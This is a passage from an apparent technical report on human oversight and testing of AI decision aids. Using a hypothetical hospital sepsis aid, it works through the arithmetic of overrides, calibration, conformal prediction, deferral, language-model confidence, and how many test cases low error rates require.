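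There is also a practical argument for human authority. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University pointed out that a good prediction does not always lead to a good decision. For example, a clinician would be right not to act on an accurate sepsis score for a dying patient who has refused further treatment. Bates expected people working with AI to improve performance more than fully autonomous systems would, but the experimental evidence is more mixed.

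Green and Rotenberg disagree less than they seem to. Rotenberg shows that somebody must be able to explain and reverse a decision, and Green shows that this person may be bad at detecting errors. A benefits agency could accept both points by giving officials real power to reverse decisions on appeal while holding itself responsible for the algorithm's error rate.

### When the aid is more accurate than its overseer

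Overrides become harder to justify as aids improve. In the notation of the team-error formula, a person's overrides reduce the total number of errors only if

q(1 − a) > (1 − q)b.

A person's overrides reduce the total number of errors only if they correct the aid's wrong advice in more cases than they spoil its correct advice. Suppose a clinician catches half of an aid's errors. If the aid errs in 10% of cases, her overrides help as long as she wrongly rejects fewer than about one in 18 of its correct recommendations. If it errs in 1% of cases, that limit falls to about one in 200.

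This counts all errors equally, but the hospital should not. If a missed case is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, treating a patient who had no alert is worthwhile when the chance of sepsis exceeds about 1%. The average chance for these patients is 0.23%, so a clinician needs evidence that makes sepsis a little over four times as likely. Dismissing an alert is worthwhile only if the chance is below 1%, and the average after an alert is 15.5%. The hospital could therefore let clinicians treat patients without alerts on their own judgment but ask for a second opinion before they dismiss an alert.

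To find out whether overrides help overall, the hospital can compare the results of its clinicians' decisions with the results of always following the aid. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) made this comparison by simulating the scores clinicians would have received if they had always followed the advice. If always following the aid gives better results, the hospital should restrict overrides to cases where clinicians have information the aid lacks, and move more of its oversight to the systemic layer.

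People may also oversee a very accurate aid less well. Bates worried that they would watch it less closely as it improved, and Gaube and colleagues warn that they may lose the skills they need for oversight without practice. In the sepsis experiment, each clinician judged one randomly selected case without advice so that the researchers could observe unaided decisions. The hospital could regularly have clinicians judge old cases without advice, which would give them some practice and show whether their unaided error rate was rising.

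## Building systems that report uncertainty and hand cases to people

Clinicians cannot reassess all 88,400 patients who had no alert, so it would help if the sepsis aid marked the ones it might have got wrong. To do this, software first checks whether the patient's data resemble the cases the developers used to build the aid. The aid then calculates a probability of sepsis, and a correction adjusts it to match how often such patients have had sepsis. Finally, a rule fixed in advance determines whether the clinician receives the patient with or without the result (withholding it is called abstention).

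### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. If the sepsis aid is well calibrated, about 30% of patients with a predicted probability of 30% have sepsis. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to patients with sepsis than to those without it. Researchers often measure discrimination by the area under the curve, as they did for the bail tools.

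An aid can have good calibration or good discrimination without the other. If it gave every patient a 2% probability of sepsis in a hospital where 2% of patients have it, it would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose whom to examine. If it gave 60% to every patient with sepsis and 40% to everyone else, it would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, because none of the patients given 40% would have sepsis.

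A change of setting can worsen calibration without affecting discrimination. A label of "90% likely" on the sepsis aid's alerts would have been accurate on the benchmark where half the patients were ill, but far too high in the emergency department, where only 15.5% of alerts are correct.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and gets 800 right, and gives 500 answers at 60% confidence and gets 300 right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the error is 6.7 points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for both.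 The Brier score reflects how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as calibration.

Developers can often repair calibration with little effort. Platt scaling passes the model's score through a curve with two adjustable parameters, and temperature scaling does something similar when there are several possible answers. The National Academies committee noted that these methods need very little data, but that developers must fit them to conditions after deployment. The data for this can be slow to arrive. A self-driving car can check its predictions of other cars' movements within seconds, but a hospital may wait days for a diagnosis and may never learn of some missed cases. These corrections normally leave the order of patients unchanged, so they cannot help an aid that ranks a sick patient below a healthy one.

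### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers with a chosen error rate. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the method to Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators in the 1990s. The standard procedure, as Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe it, has four steps:

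1. Set aside n cases with known answers that the developers did not use to train the model.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and output all those at or below the threshold.

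With 999 cases and a 5% error allowance, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, because (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. Suppose that score is 0.90. The output then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10%. A patient with probabilities of 55% for a viral infection, 30% for sepsis, 12% for a drug reaction and 3% for anything else gets a set of the first three diagnoses. A patient with 97% for a viral infection gets a set containing only that diagnosis, and the smaller set indicates less doubt.

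The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, the score of her correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95% chance of falling among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. This argument requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Because a set that lists every diagnosis always contains the correct one, even a poor model can meet the same guarantee with larger sets.

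Conformal prediction's guarantee is an average over cases. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives an example where the method returns a set of two diseases, and interprets this as a 95% probability that the patient has one of them. That claim is too strong for an individual patient, because the sets may include the correct disease in nearly all easy cases but miss it in many hard ones.

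An average guarantee could be worthless to the hospital. The sets could leave out sepsis for all 2,000 patients who have it and still be wrong for only 2% of patients, within the 5% allowance. A clinician who relied on the sets would miss every case. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) makes the same point with a simulated expert who always picks the right answer if the set contains it, so the expert's accuracy on a rare class equals the share of cases in that class whose sets include the right answer.

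The remedy is to calculate a separate threshold using data from patients with sepsis. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) reports that Lu and colleagues maintained the guarantee across demographic groups in skin images by calibrating each group separately. But this requires enough data on each group. If 2% of patients have sepsis, the hospital would have to review about 50,000 records to find 999 patients with sepsis.

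The guarantee formally holds for small samples too, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on samples that are too small. With 19 cases and a 5% error allowance, the threshold is the largest score. The sets are right 95% of the time on average over all possible samples of 19, but a hospital has only one sample. There is about a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all 19 scores fall in the lowest 90% of the population's scores, in which case the sets will be right for fewer than 90% of new patients. With 999 cases, the share of new patients for whom the sets are right usually stays within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%.

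The guarantee also fails once the data shift. If the laboratory buys a new blood analyser, new patients are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the sets may be wrong far more than 5% of the time with no visible sign.

### Detecting inputs outside the operational domain

A model that chooses among known diagnoses has to divide all the probability among them. It may therefore give a high probability to a listed disease when the patient has one that is not on the list. Neither recalibration nor conformal prediction solves this, because both use past cases with known answers. The aid needs a separate check on whether the input belongs to its operational domain. This check is related to the competence modelling that the National Academies committee wants.

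Some checks are fixed rules. For example, the sepsis aid can withhold a score if the patient is under 18 or the blood results are more than an hour old. Other checks are statistical. Software can measure how far a patient's data are from the nearest training cases, or run several separately trained models and flag patients for whom their predictions disagree. Developers then choose how unusual an input must be before the aid abstains.

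Rare events make this choice difficult, as they do for sepsis alerts. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 100,000 patients a year fall outside the domain. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 5,075 patients, of whom only 80, or 1.6%, are outside the domain.

We also can't be confident of the 80%, because developers can test the detector only on unusual cases they thought of. The National Academies committee considers it difficult to anticipate how new kinds of cases will arise in use, and called for benchmark datasets for this kind of detection. Some changes leave the inputs looking normal. If doctors start giving antibiotics earlier, for example, each patient's data may still resemble the training data even though the relationship between those data and later sepsis has changed.

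### Selective prediction and learning to defer

In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining cases to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. In many of these designs, nobody reviews the answered cases, so an organisation that adopts one has automated those decisions.

Suppose an aid errs in 5% of all cases but in 17% of the hardest fifth. It must then err in 2% of the others, since 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%. If it passes the hardest fifth to people, its error rate on the cases it keeps falls from 5% to 2%, and a vendor could truthfully advertise an aid that is 98% accurate when it answers. But someone still has to decide the hard cases. If people err in 15% of them, the total is

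0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2% = 4.6%.

If a system that handles 100,000 cases a year handed 20,000 of them to people, they would prevent 400 errors, or one for every 50 cases handed over. If people's error rate on those cases were above 17%, handing them over would add errors.

An organisation could easily miss this by using people's average error rate. If clinicians err in 10% of all cases, the same formula gives a total error rate of 3.6%, which is too low because the cases handed to them are harder than average for them too.

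Learning to defer tries to avoid the problem by also modelling the person. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), the best rule passes a case on when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer, even if the model's confidence is high. Suppose the hardest fifth consists of two equal groups. In one, a bedside examination settles the question and people err in 5% of cases. In the other, the evidence is murky and they err in 25%. The average is still 15%. If the aid errs in 17% of both groups and hands over only the patients whom an examination would help, total error is

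0.1 × 5% + 0.1 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.8%.

This is better than 4.6% and halves the work for people. But to apply the rule, the hospital needs records of clinicians' errors on each kind of case, and their error rates must stay the same once the aid starts choosing which cases they see.

### Experiments with prediction sets and deferral

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether people benefit from conformal sets in a preregistered trial with 450 paid participants. Each participant identified either objects photographed from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing that a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw conformal sets. The researchers matched the error rates of the two kinds of set, so the conformal sets differed only in that they were smaller on average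 and their size varied with the model's uncertainty.

People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three fixed suggestions on all three tasks, and more accurate than people given no help. On the emotions task, they scored 59.1%, against 55.4% with fixed suggestions. They were not consistently faster. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. A better model produces more of these single-answer sets, so it helped people more.

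The model alone beat the assisted participants on emotions, where it scored 67.2%, and on names. People with conformal sets beat the model only on the photographs, where unaided people also beat it. This matches the pattern in the pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. The participants learned the right answer after every decision, which clinicians seldom do, and nobody's health depended on the result. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds a theoretical problem. A set of three diagnoses does not show how likely each one is, so there is no single best way to act on it.

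The evidence on deferral is more mixed. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) begins by examining which cases three deferral methods, trained on chest X-rays, hand to people. Only 3.21% of the X-rays belonged to the rarer class. When the methods handed over about 10% of all X-rays, they handed over 38% to 48% of that class. This could be an advantage for sepsis, because more of the sick patients would reach a clinician.

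The researchers then tested how a lopsided mix affects people's accuracy. Each of 226 participants classified 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth, without feedback. Participants whose images were 90% smooth classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% for people who saw an even mix. Those who saw mostly non-smooth images also did worse on the non-smooth ones.

The statistical test found no overall difference between the groups, but it weighted both classes equally, so gains on the rare class cancelled losses on the common one. In practice, 90% of cases would come from the common class. The raw averages were 75% for the even mix and about 65% for the lopsided ones. A much smaller effect would matter in the worked example, where raising people's error rate on hard cases from 15% to 17% by giving them only hard cases would eliminate the benefit of deferral.

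The cause is less certain. In an exploratory analysis, participants with lopsided mixes made more mistakes when they changed their answer after a long run of identical ones, perhaps because they expected a more even split. Studies of airport security and breast screening have found the opposite problem, that people overlook rare targets, which would be worse with sepsis. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling users that the mix may be uneven.

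Hemmer and colleagues found in 2023 that people felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on cases a model had deferred to them than on randomly chosen ones. Bondi and colleagues found in 2022 that people anchored on the model's prediction if they saw it with a deferred case. A hospital should therefore hide the model's prediction when it defers a case.

### How well language models state their confidence

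Users of a chatbot usually cannot see its internal probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence in their answers. Stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of the answers were correct.

The gap was widest on hard questions. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then estimated the chance that the guess was close. On average, they put the chance of being within one year at 34.2%, when the true probability was 9.6%. They put the chance of being within 20 years at 80.5%, when the true probability was 92.0%. This pattern is a problem for deferral, which depends on confidence being low in the cases where errors are common. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before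 answering, did much better. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability in this test, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Five had worse Brier scores than a program that guessed at random and always stated 25%. The researchers also report that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same Brier score to three decimals, 0.103.

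*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example, from tests of six models on 2,000 medical questions. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth in calibration, with an average calibration error of 9.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate, at 88.6%, but had the smallest calibration error, 6.0 points. The average calibration error also varied by specialty, from 4.1 points for skin conditions to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. Chance may explain part of this variation, because each specialty had only 100 questions, but a hospital should still check calibration in its own field.

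In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer to each of 500 medical questions with the option "insufficient information". None of the five models chose that option more than 38.2% of the time, and GPT-5 chose it only 19.2% of the time. However, the questions still contained the information needed to answer them, so "none of these" would have been a more accurate option and a fairer test.

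GPT-5's average confidence fell from about 81% on the original questions to 69% on the altered ones, and it gave wrong answers with more than 80% confidence on only 18.6% of the altered questions. A rule that withheld answers with confidence of 80% or lower would therefore have stopped most of its errors. The rule would probably also have withheld many correct answers to the original questions, because GPT-5's average confidence on those was barely above 80%.

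A model's internal data may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found lower (better) Brier scores for the probabilities that models assigned to their answers than for their stated confidence, though the scores for GPT-4o were close, at 0.09 and 0.10. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but in a pattern of activity almost unrelated to the one behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the output to match that information reduced calibration error. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model may not be able to make this adjustment.

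Newer models have replaced nearly all of those in these studies and may state their confidence more accurately. The differences between models released at about the same time are a reason to test each one.

### Workload, fatigue and silence

Every abstention takes somebody's time. In the worked example, people receive 20,000 cases a year, or about 55 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes nearly 1,700 hours a year, almost a full-time job. The aid would have been right in 16,600 of those cases. A stricter confidence threshold prevents more of the aid's errors but also sends people more cases that the aid would have handled correctly.

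Tired people make more errors, so handing a person one case can affect how well they judge the next. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. The paper proposes a system that accounts for how people improve with practice and then decline with fatigue when it decides which cases to hand over. Its evaluation used simulated people. Such a system might leave more hard cases to the aid late in a shift, which would reduce errors only if the clinician had become less accurate than the aid on those cases.

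Abstention can also mislead people who don't notice it. A clinician who sees no sepsis alert may assume the aid rated the patient low-risk, when it actually abstained or never received the blood results. Suppose the aid abstains on 5,000 patients a year, of whom 200 have sepsis. If clinicians overlooked 5% of those 200 because the missing alert reassured them, the 10 missed cases would use up the hospital's annual limit.

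The deferral experiments did not test this, because participants knew that they had to decide every case. The closest evidence is that people more often missed targets that software had not highlighted. The hospital can reduce the risk by showing "not assessed" as a separate result, with the reason, and assigning the patient to a named clinician. It also needs a deadline for the hand-over, because a patient with sepsis may deteriorate while waiting for someone to pick up the case. Pan and colleagues list late escalation as a separate failure.

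## Testing the AI system before use: how much evidence a low error rate needs

The calculations for the sepsis hospital used an assumed sensitivity of 90% for the aid, but somebody has to measure the sensitivity before clinicians rely on the aid. Measuring a moderate error rate takes fairly few cases. About 385 patients with sepsis are enough to estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within 3 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence. Very low error rates need far more cases, because a small test will probably contain no failures whether or not the aid is good enough.

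### How many error-free cases a claim needs

Suppose a vendor claims that an aid errs in fewer than one case in 1,000, and a hospital tests it on n cases without finding an error. If the aid's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants an aid that breaches the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so it sets p to the limit and solves for n:

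(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p the answer is close to 3/p, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

The last row shows aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. At 100,000 decisions a year, the hospital would need about 30,000 years to collect enough cases.

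The 95% confidence describes the test, which an aid with an error rate exactly at the limit would pass 5% of the time. A vendor that tested ten such aids would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one pass.

The hospital could do without other safeguards if an aid caught 99.5% of sepsis cases. Only patients who have sepsis count towards that claim, and the hospital would need 598 of them in a row without a miss. At a base rate of 2%, it would have to collect about 29,900 patients to find them. A good aid could still fail this test. One that missed 0.25% of cases, half the permitted rate, would get through all 598 only 22% of the time. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer but longer:

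| Misses allowed | Sepsis patients needed | Chance that an aid with half the permitted miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 22% |
| 1 | About 950 | 31% |
| 3 | About 1,550 | 46% |

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and come from real use, that the aid doesn't change during the test, and that the testers recognise every error. Related cases weaken the evidence. If 3,000 test records came from 300 patients, and the aid was always right or always wrong about all ten of a patient's records, an error-free test would rule out only error rates above about 1%.

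### Why testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a perfect record should reassure someone who starts with no opinion about the software. In their model, software that has run for a time t₀ without failing has this probability of surviving a further time t:

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

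If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so software that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000. If we count decisions instead of hours, an aid that had made no errors in a 3,000-case test would have about a 3% chance of making none in the hospital's next 100,000 decisions.

Developers can also fix each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. Later fixes improve reliability less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, its developers had tested it for 22 times as long as its estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70.

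In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one. Fixing faults during testing would not shorten the process enough. Extrapolating from the improvement seen in six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

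They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. A system that handled one input a day could reach the same standard after 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second. The sepsis aid seems to qualify, since a computer at that speed could replay a year of the hospital's records in under three hours. But the hospital has a limited number of records, and someone has to establish whether each patient had sepsis.

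In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation and the method of judging the answers could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, contrary to what some readers had supposed. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

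### What earlier evidence can add

An assessor usually has some opinion of an aid before testing it, perhaps because the vendor has a good record or a similar aid has worked well elsewhere. Bayesian statistics combines such prior beliefs with test results, but the answer can depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposed a cautious version in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation assumes the least favourable prior consistent with them.

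Say the assessor has confidence c, before any tests, that the error rate is no higher than some very low value e. The hospital wants to know whether the rate is below a less demanding limit p. In the worst case, the good possibilities all sit at e and the bad ones sit just above p, where they are hardest to detect. After n error-free cases, the confidence that the rate is below p is then at least

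c(1 − e)ⁿ / [c(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ].

If the assessor is initially 90% confident that the aid errs in no more than one case in 10,000, about 830 error-free cases justify 95% confidence that it errs in fewer than one in 1,000. If the initial confidence is only 50%, about 3,270 cases are needed. This exceeds the 2,995 from the simpler formula because the calculation gives the probability that this particular aid meets the limit, which is harder to establish.

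If both rates are scaled down to support a claim of one error in a billion cases, an assessor who was already 90% confident of an error rate of one in ten billion would still need about 830 million error-free cases to reach 95% confidence in the claim. An assessor who started with 95% confidence would need no tests, but the claim would then depend entirely on whatever justified that prior confidence.

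A good track record rarely justifies that much. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the probability is about 92%. Even that figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

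Prior evidence can support stronger claims about simple software. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that good development practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it has a particular low failure rate. Engineers could plausibly argue that the code behind the hospital's blood-pressure rule has no faults, though the rule itself would still miss some patients. They can't argue this for a machine-learning aid, because some error is inherent in it.

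### Flaws in the test cases

The sample-size formula gives the number of test cases needed, but it assumes the cases are sound. One common flaw is leakage, where the aid has information during the test that it would not have in use. A language model's training data may have included the test questions, or a patient's record may contain the answer. If the sepsis aid's inputs include antibiotic orders, it can appear to predict sepsis that a clinician has already started treating. Keeping the test data from developers prevents the first kind of leak. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) launched a voluntary program that tests models on data their developers have not seen. This does not prevent the second kind, because the antibiotic orders are still in the patients' records.

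An aid may also learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the test data for the wrong reason. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found that a network could tell which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one system than in the other, so recognising the source helped to predict the diagnosis. This shortcut would be useless at a hospital whose X-rays were not in the network's training data.

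Errors in the reference labels, the answers that testers treat as correct, can make an aid look worse or better than it is. If 2% of the labels in a 2,995-case test were wrong, a perfect aid would appear to make about 60 errors. In sepsis, making the aid look better may be more dangerous. If nobody diagnosed a patient's sepsis, the test counts the aid's failure to flag it as correct.

Language-model benchmarks have similar problems. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models on τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, but used only 26 of its 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Models scored higher on the clean tasks, and their stated confidence looked better calibrated. A model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

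### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

External validation means testing an aid on data from places or periods not used to build it. It can expose both shortcuts and unrepresentative test sites. The best-known example is the validation of a sepsis aid from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

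They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 (7%) of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was therefore 33%, far below the imaginary aid's 90%. Twelve percent of its alerts were correct.

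Epic objected that the researchers had not done the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. The lack of tuning could explain part of the result, since a lower threshold would have caught more cases, though with more alerts. But a lower threshold would not have closed the gap in the area under the curve, which does not depend on the threshold. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and that it now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before use.

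Later research suggested that some of the original model's apparent skill came from leakage, in this case data that existed only because clinicians already suspected sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) separated predictions made before clinicians had recognised sepsis from those made afterwards. On the earlier predictions alone, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

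The 2021 figures describe a version that Epic has since replaced, so a hospital should not use them to decide whether to buy the current one. External validation also has limits, because one university hospital may be as unusual as the vendor's own sites. A hospital should test any aid on its own past patients before relying on it, and score only the predictions that came early enough to help.

### Subgroups and stress tests

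Even at the right hospital, the aid can perform well on average but badly for one group of patients. In a test of 1,000 people with sepsis, 50 might be on dialysis. If the aid detected sepsis in 70% of them and 91% of the rest, its overall sensitivity would still be about 90%. Fifty patients are also too few to measure that 70% precisely, since the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points would take more than 320 dialysis patients with sepsis.

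Checking many groups creates false alarms. Even if the aid served everyone equally well, a hospital that tested 20 independent groups at the usual 5% significance level would have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference. The hospital should therefore choose the important groups in advance and check any surprising result on new patients.

Stress testing is a search for conditions that make an aid fail. For the sepsis aid, testers could remove a blood result, delay it by two hours or change its units. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a technical reason to stress test separately from ordinary testing. Engineers usually test a machine at selected points and assume that it behaves smoothly between them. When an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound,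 they know from physics where to look. No comparable theory exists for most machine-learning models, and a tiny change in the input can produce a very different output. Standard test designs therefore tend to make these models look more predictable than they are.

The guidebook recommends that testers measure average and worst-case performance by different methods. To find the worst cases, testers search for inputs that make the model fail, using each result to choose the next input. This finds failures efficiently but doesn't measure how often they occur in use. Ten failures in 100 deliberately difficult cases do not imply a 10% error rate, and if the search finds no failures, its cases still can't be counted toward the sample size the formula requires. For an error budget like the hospital's, testers also need to estimate how common the difficult cases are.

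### Repeated runs of language models

Many statistical aids return the same score whenever they receive the same data. A language model may not, so one correct answer is weak evidence about the next. If a model has a 95% chance of being right each time it runs, and the runs are independent, it is right in all five of five runs with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77%.

The average does not show how errors are distributed across cases. A model that is always right on 95% of cases and always wrong on the rest averages 95%, and it is right in all five runs on 95% of cases. A model that is always right on 90% of cases and right half the time on the other 10% also averages 95%, but it is right in all five runs on only about 90% of cases. Testers can distinguish these models only by running each case several times. Pan and colleagues recommend that developers report the share of cases that a system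 gets right in every run.

How a hospital can deal with errors depends on whether they vary between runs or recur on the same patients. If each run has an independent 5% chance of error, taking the majority answer from five runs cuts the error rate to about 0.1%. If the model always fails on the same patients, voting doesn't help, but the hospital may be able to identify those patients and send them to a clinician. Five runs on 600 cases are also no substitute for testing 3,000 different cases, because repetition adds no new patients.

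Rabanser and colleagues ran such a test on AI agents. Their study first circulated in February 2026, and a later version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted the τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were.

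The study measured consistency of outcome by averaging (2s − 1)² across tasks, where s is the share of successful runs on each task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Newer models broke fewer rules and stated their confidence more accurately, but on GAIA their confidence did not separate successes from failures noticeably better than that of older models. Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only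 a little over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

The low outcome consistency is more informative than the overall score, which depends on debatable choices. A third of the score is consistency, which includes whether an agent takes the same steps and uses similar resources each time. That may matter to an auditor, but a clinician is no worse off if the agent reaches the right answer by different steps. The researchers also left safety out of the average and reported it separately. They tested agents on only two benchmarks and built one type of agent for each.

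Rabanser and colleagues also argue that an agent acting alone needs higher reliability than one whose output a person reviews, because the reviewer can catch errors. This is reasonable, but review can be a weak safeguard, as the nurses and physicians who followed wrong advice show. An organisation should measure what share of errors its reviewers catch and lower its reliability requirement only as far as that share justifies.

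### Official guidance on testing

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a consensus study for the US Air Force, found that the service tested AI with ad hoc, inconsistent methods that would not scale up. The Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI or for measuring how well people and AI systems work together. The study also found that nobody below the secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to fix this across the department, and it recommended putting a senior official in charge of the work.

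The committee also found that AI blurs the traditional military division between developmental tests, in which engineers check whether a system meets its requirements, and operational tests, in which users try it under realistic conditions. Developers of AI systems keep changing them after delivery, so the committee wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life. The sample sizes above make it hard to retest after every change. The hospital sees about 167 patients with sepsis a month and would need more than three and a half months to collect 598. If the vendor updated the aid every month, each version would be replaced before the hospital had enough cases to test it. The hospital could instead run each new version on stored cases, as long as the vendor never saw them and could not tune the aid to pass.

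The Defense Department's February 2025 guidebook filled part of the gap the committee had identified. It advises government test teams to join a project early, while they can still help make its requirements testable. It also warns that mean time between failures is too simple a measure of reliability for machine learning. The first edition leaves most of the detail on generative AI to later editions.

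In August 2026 NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which is meant for organisations in any field. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. A hospital would start with its objective, such as missing no more than 10 cases a year. It would then design tests relevant to that objective, run them, and work out which conclusions the results support.

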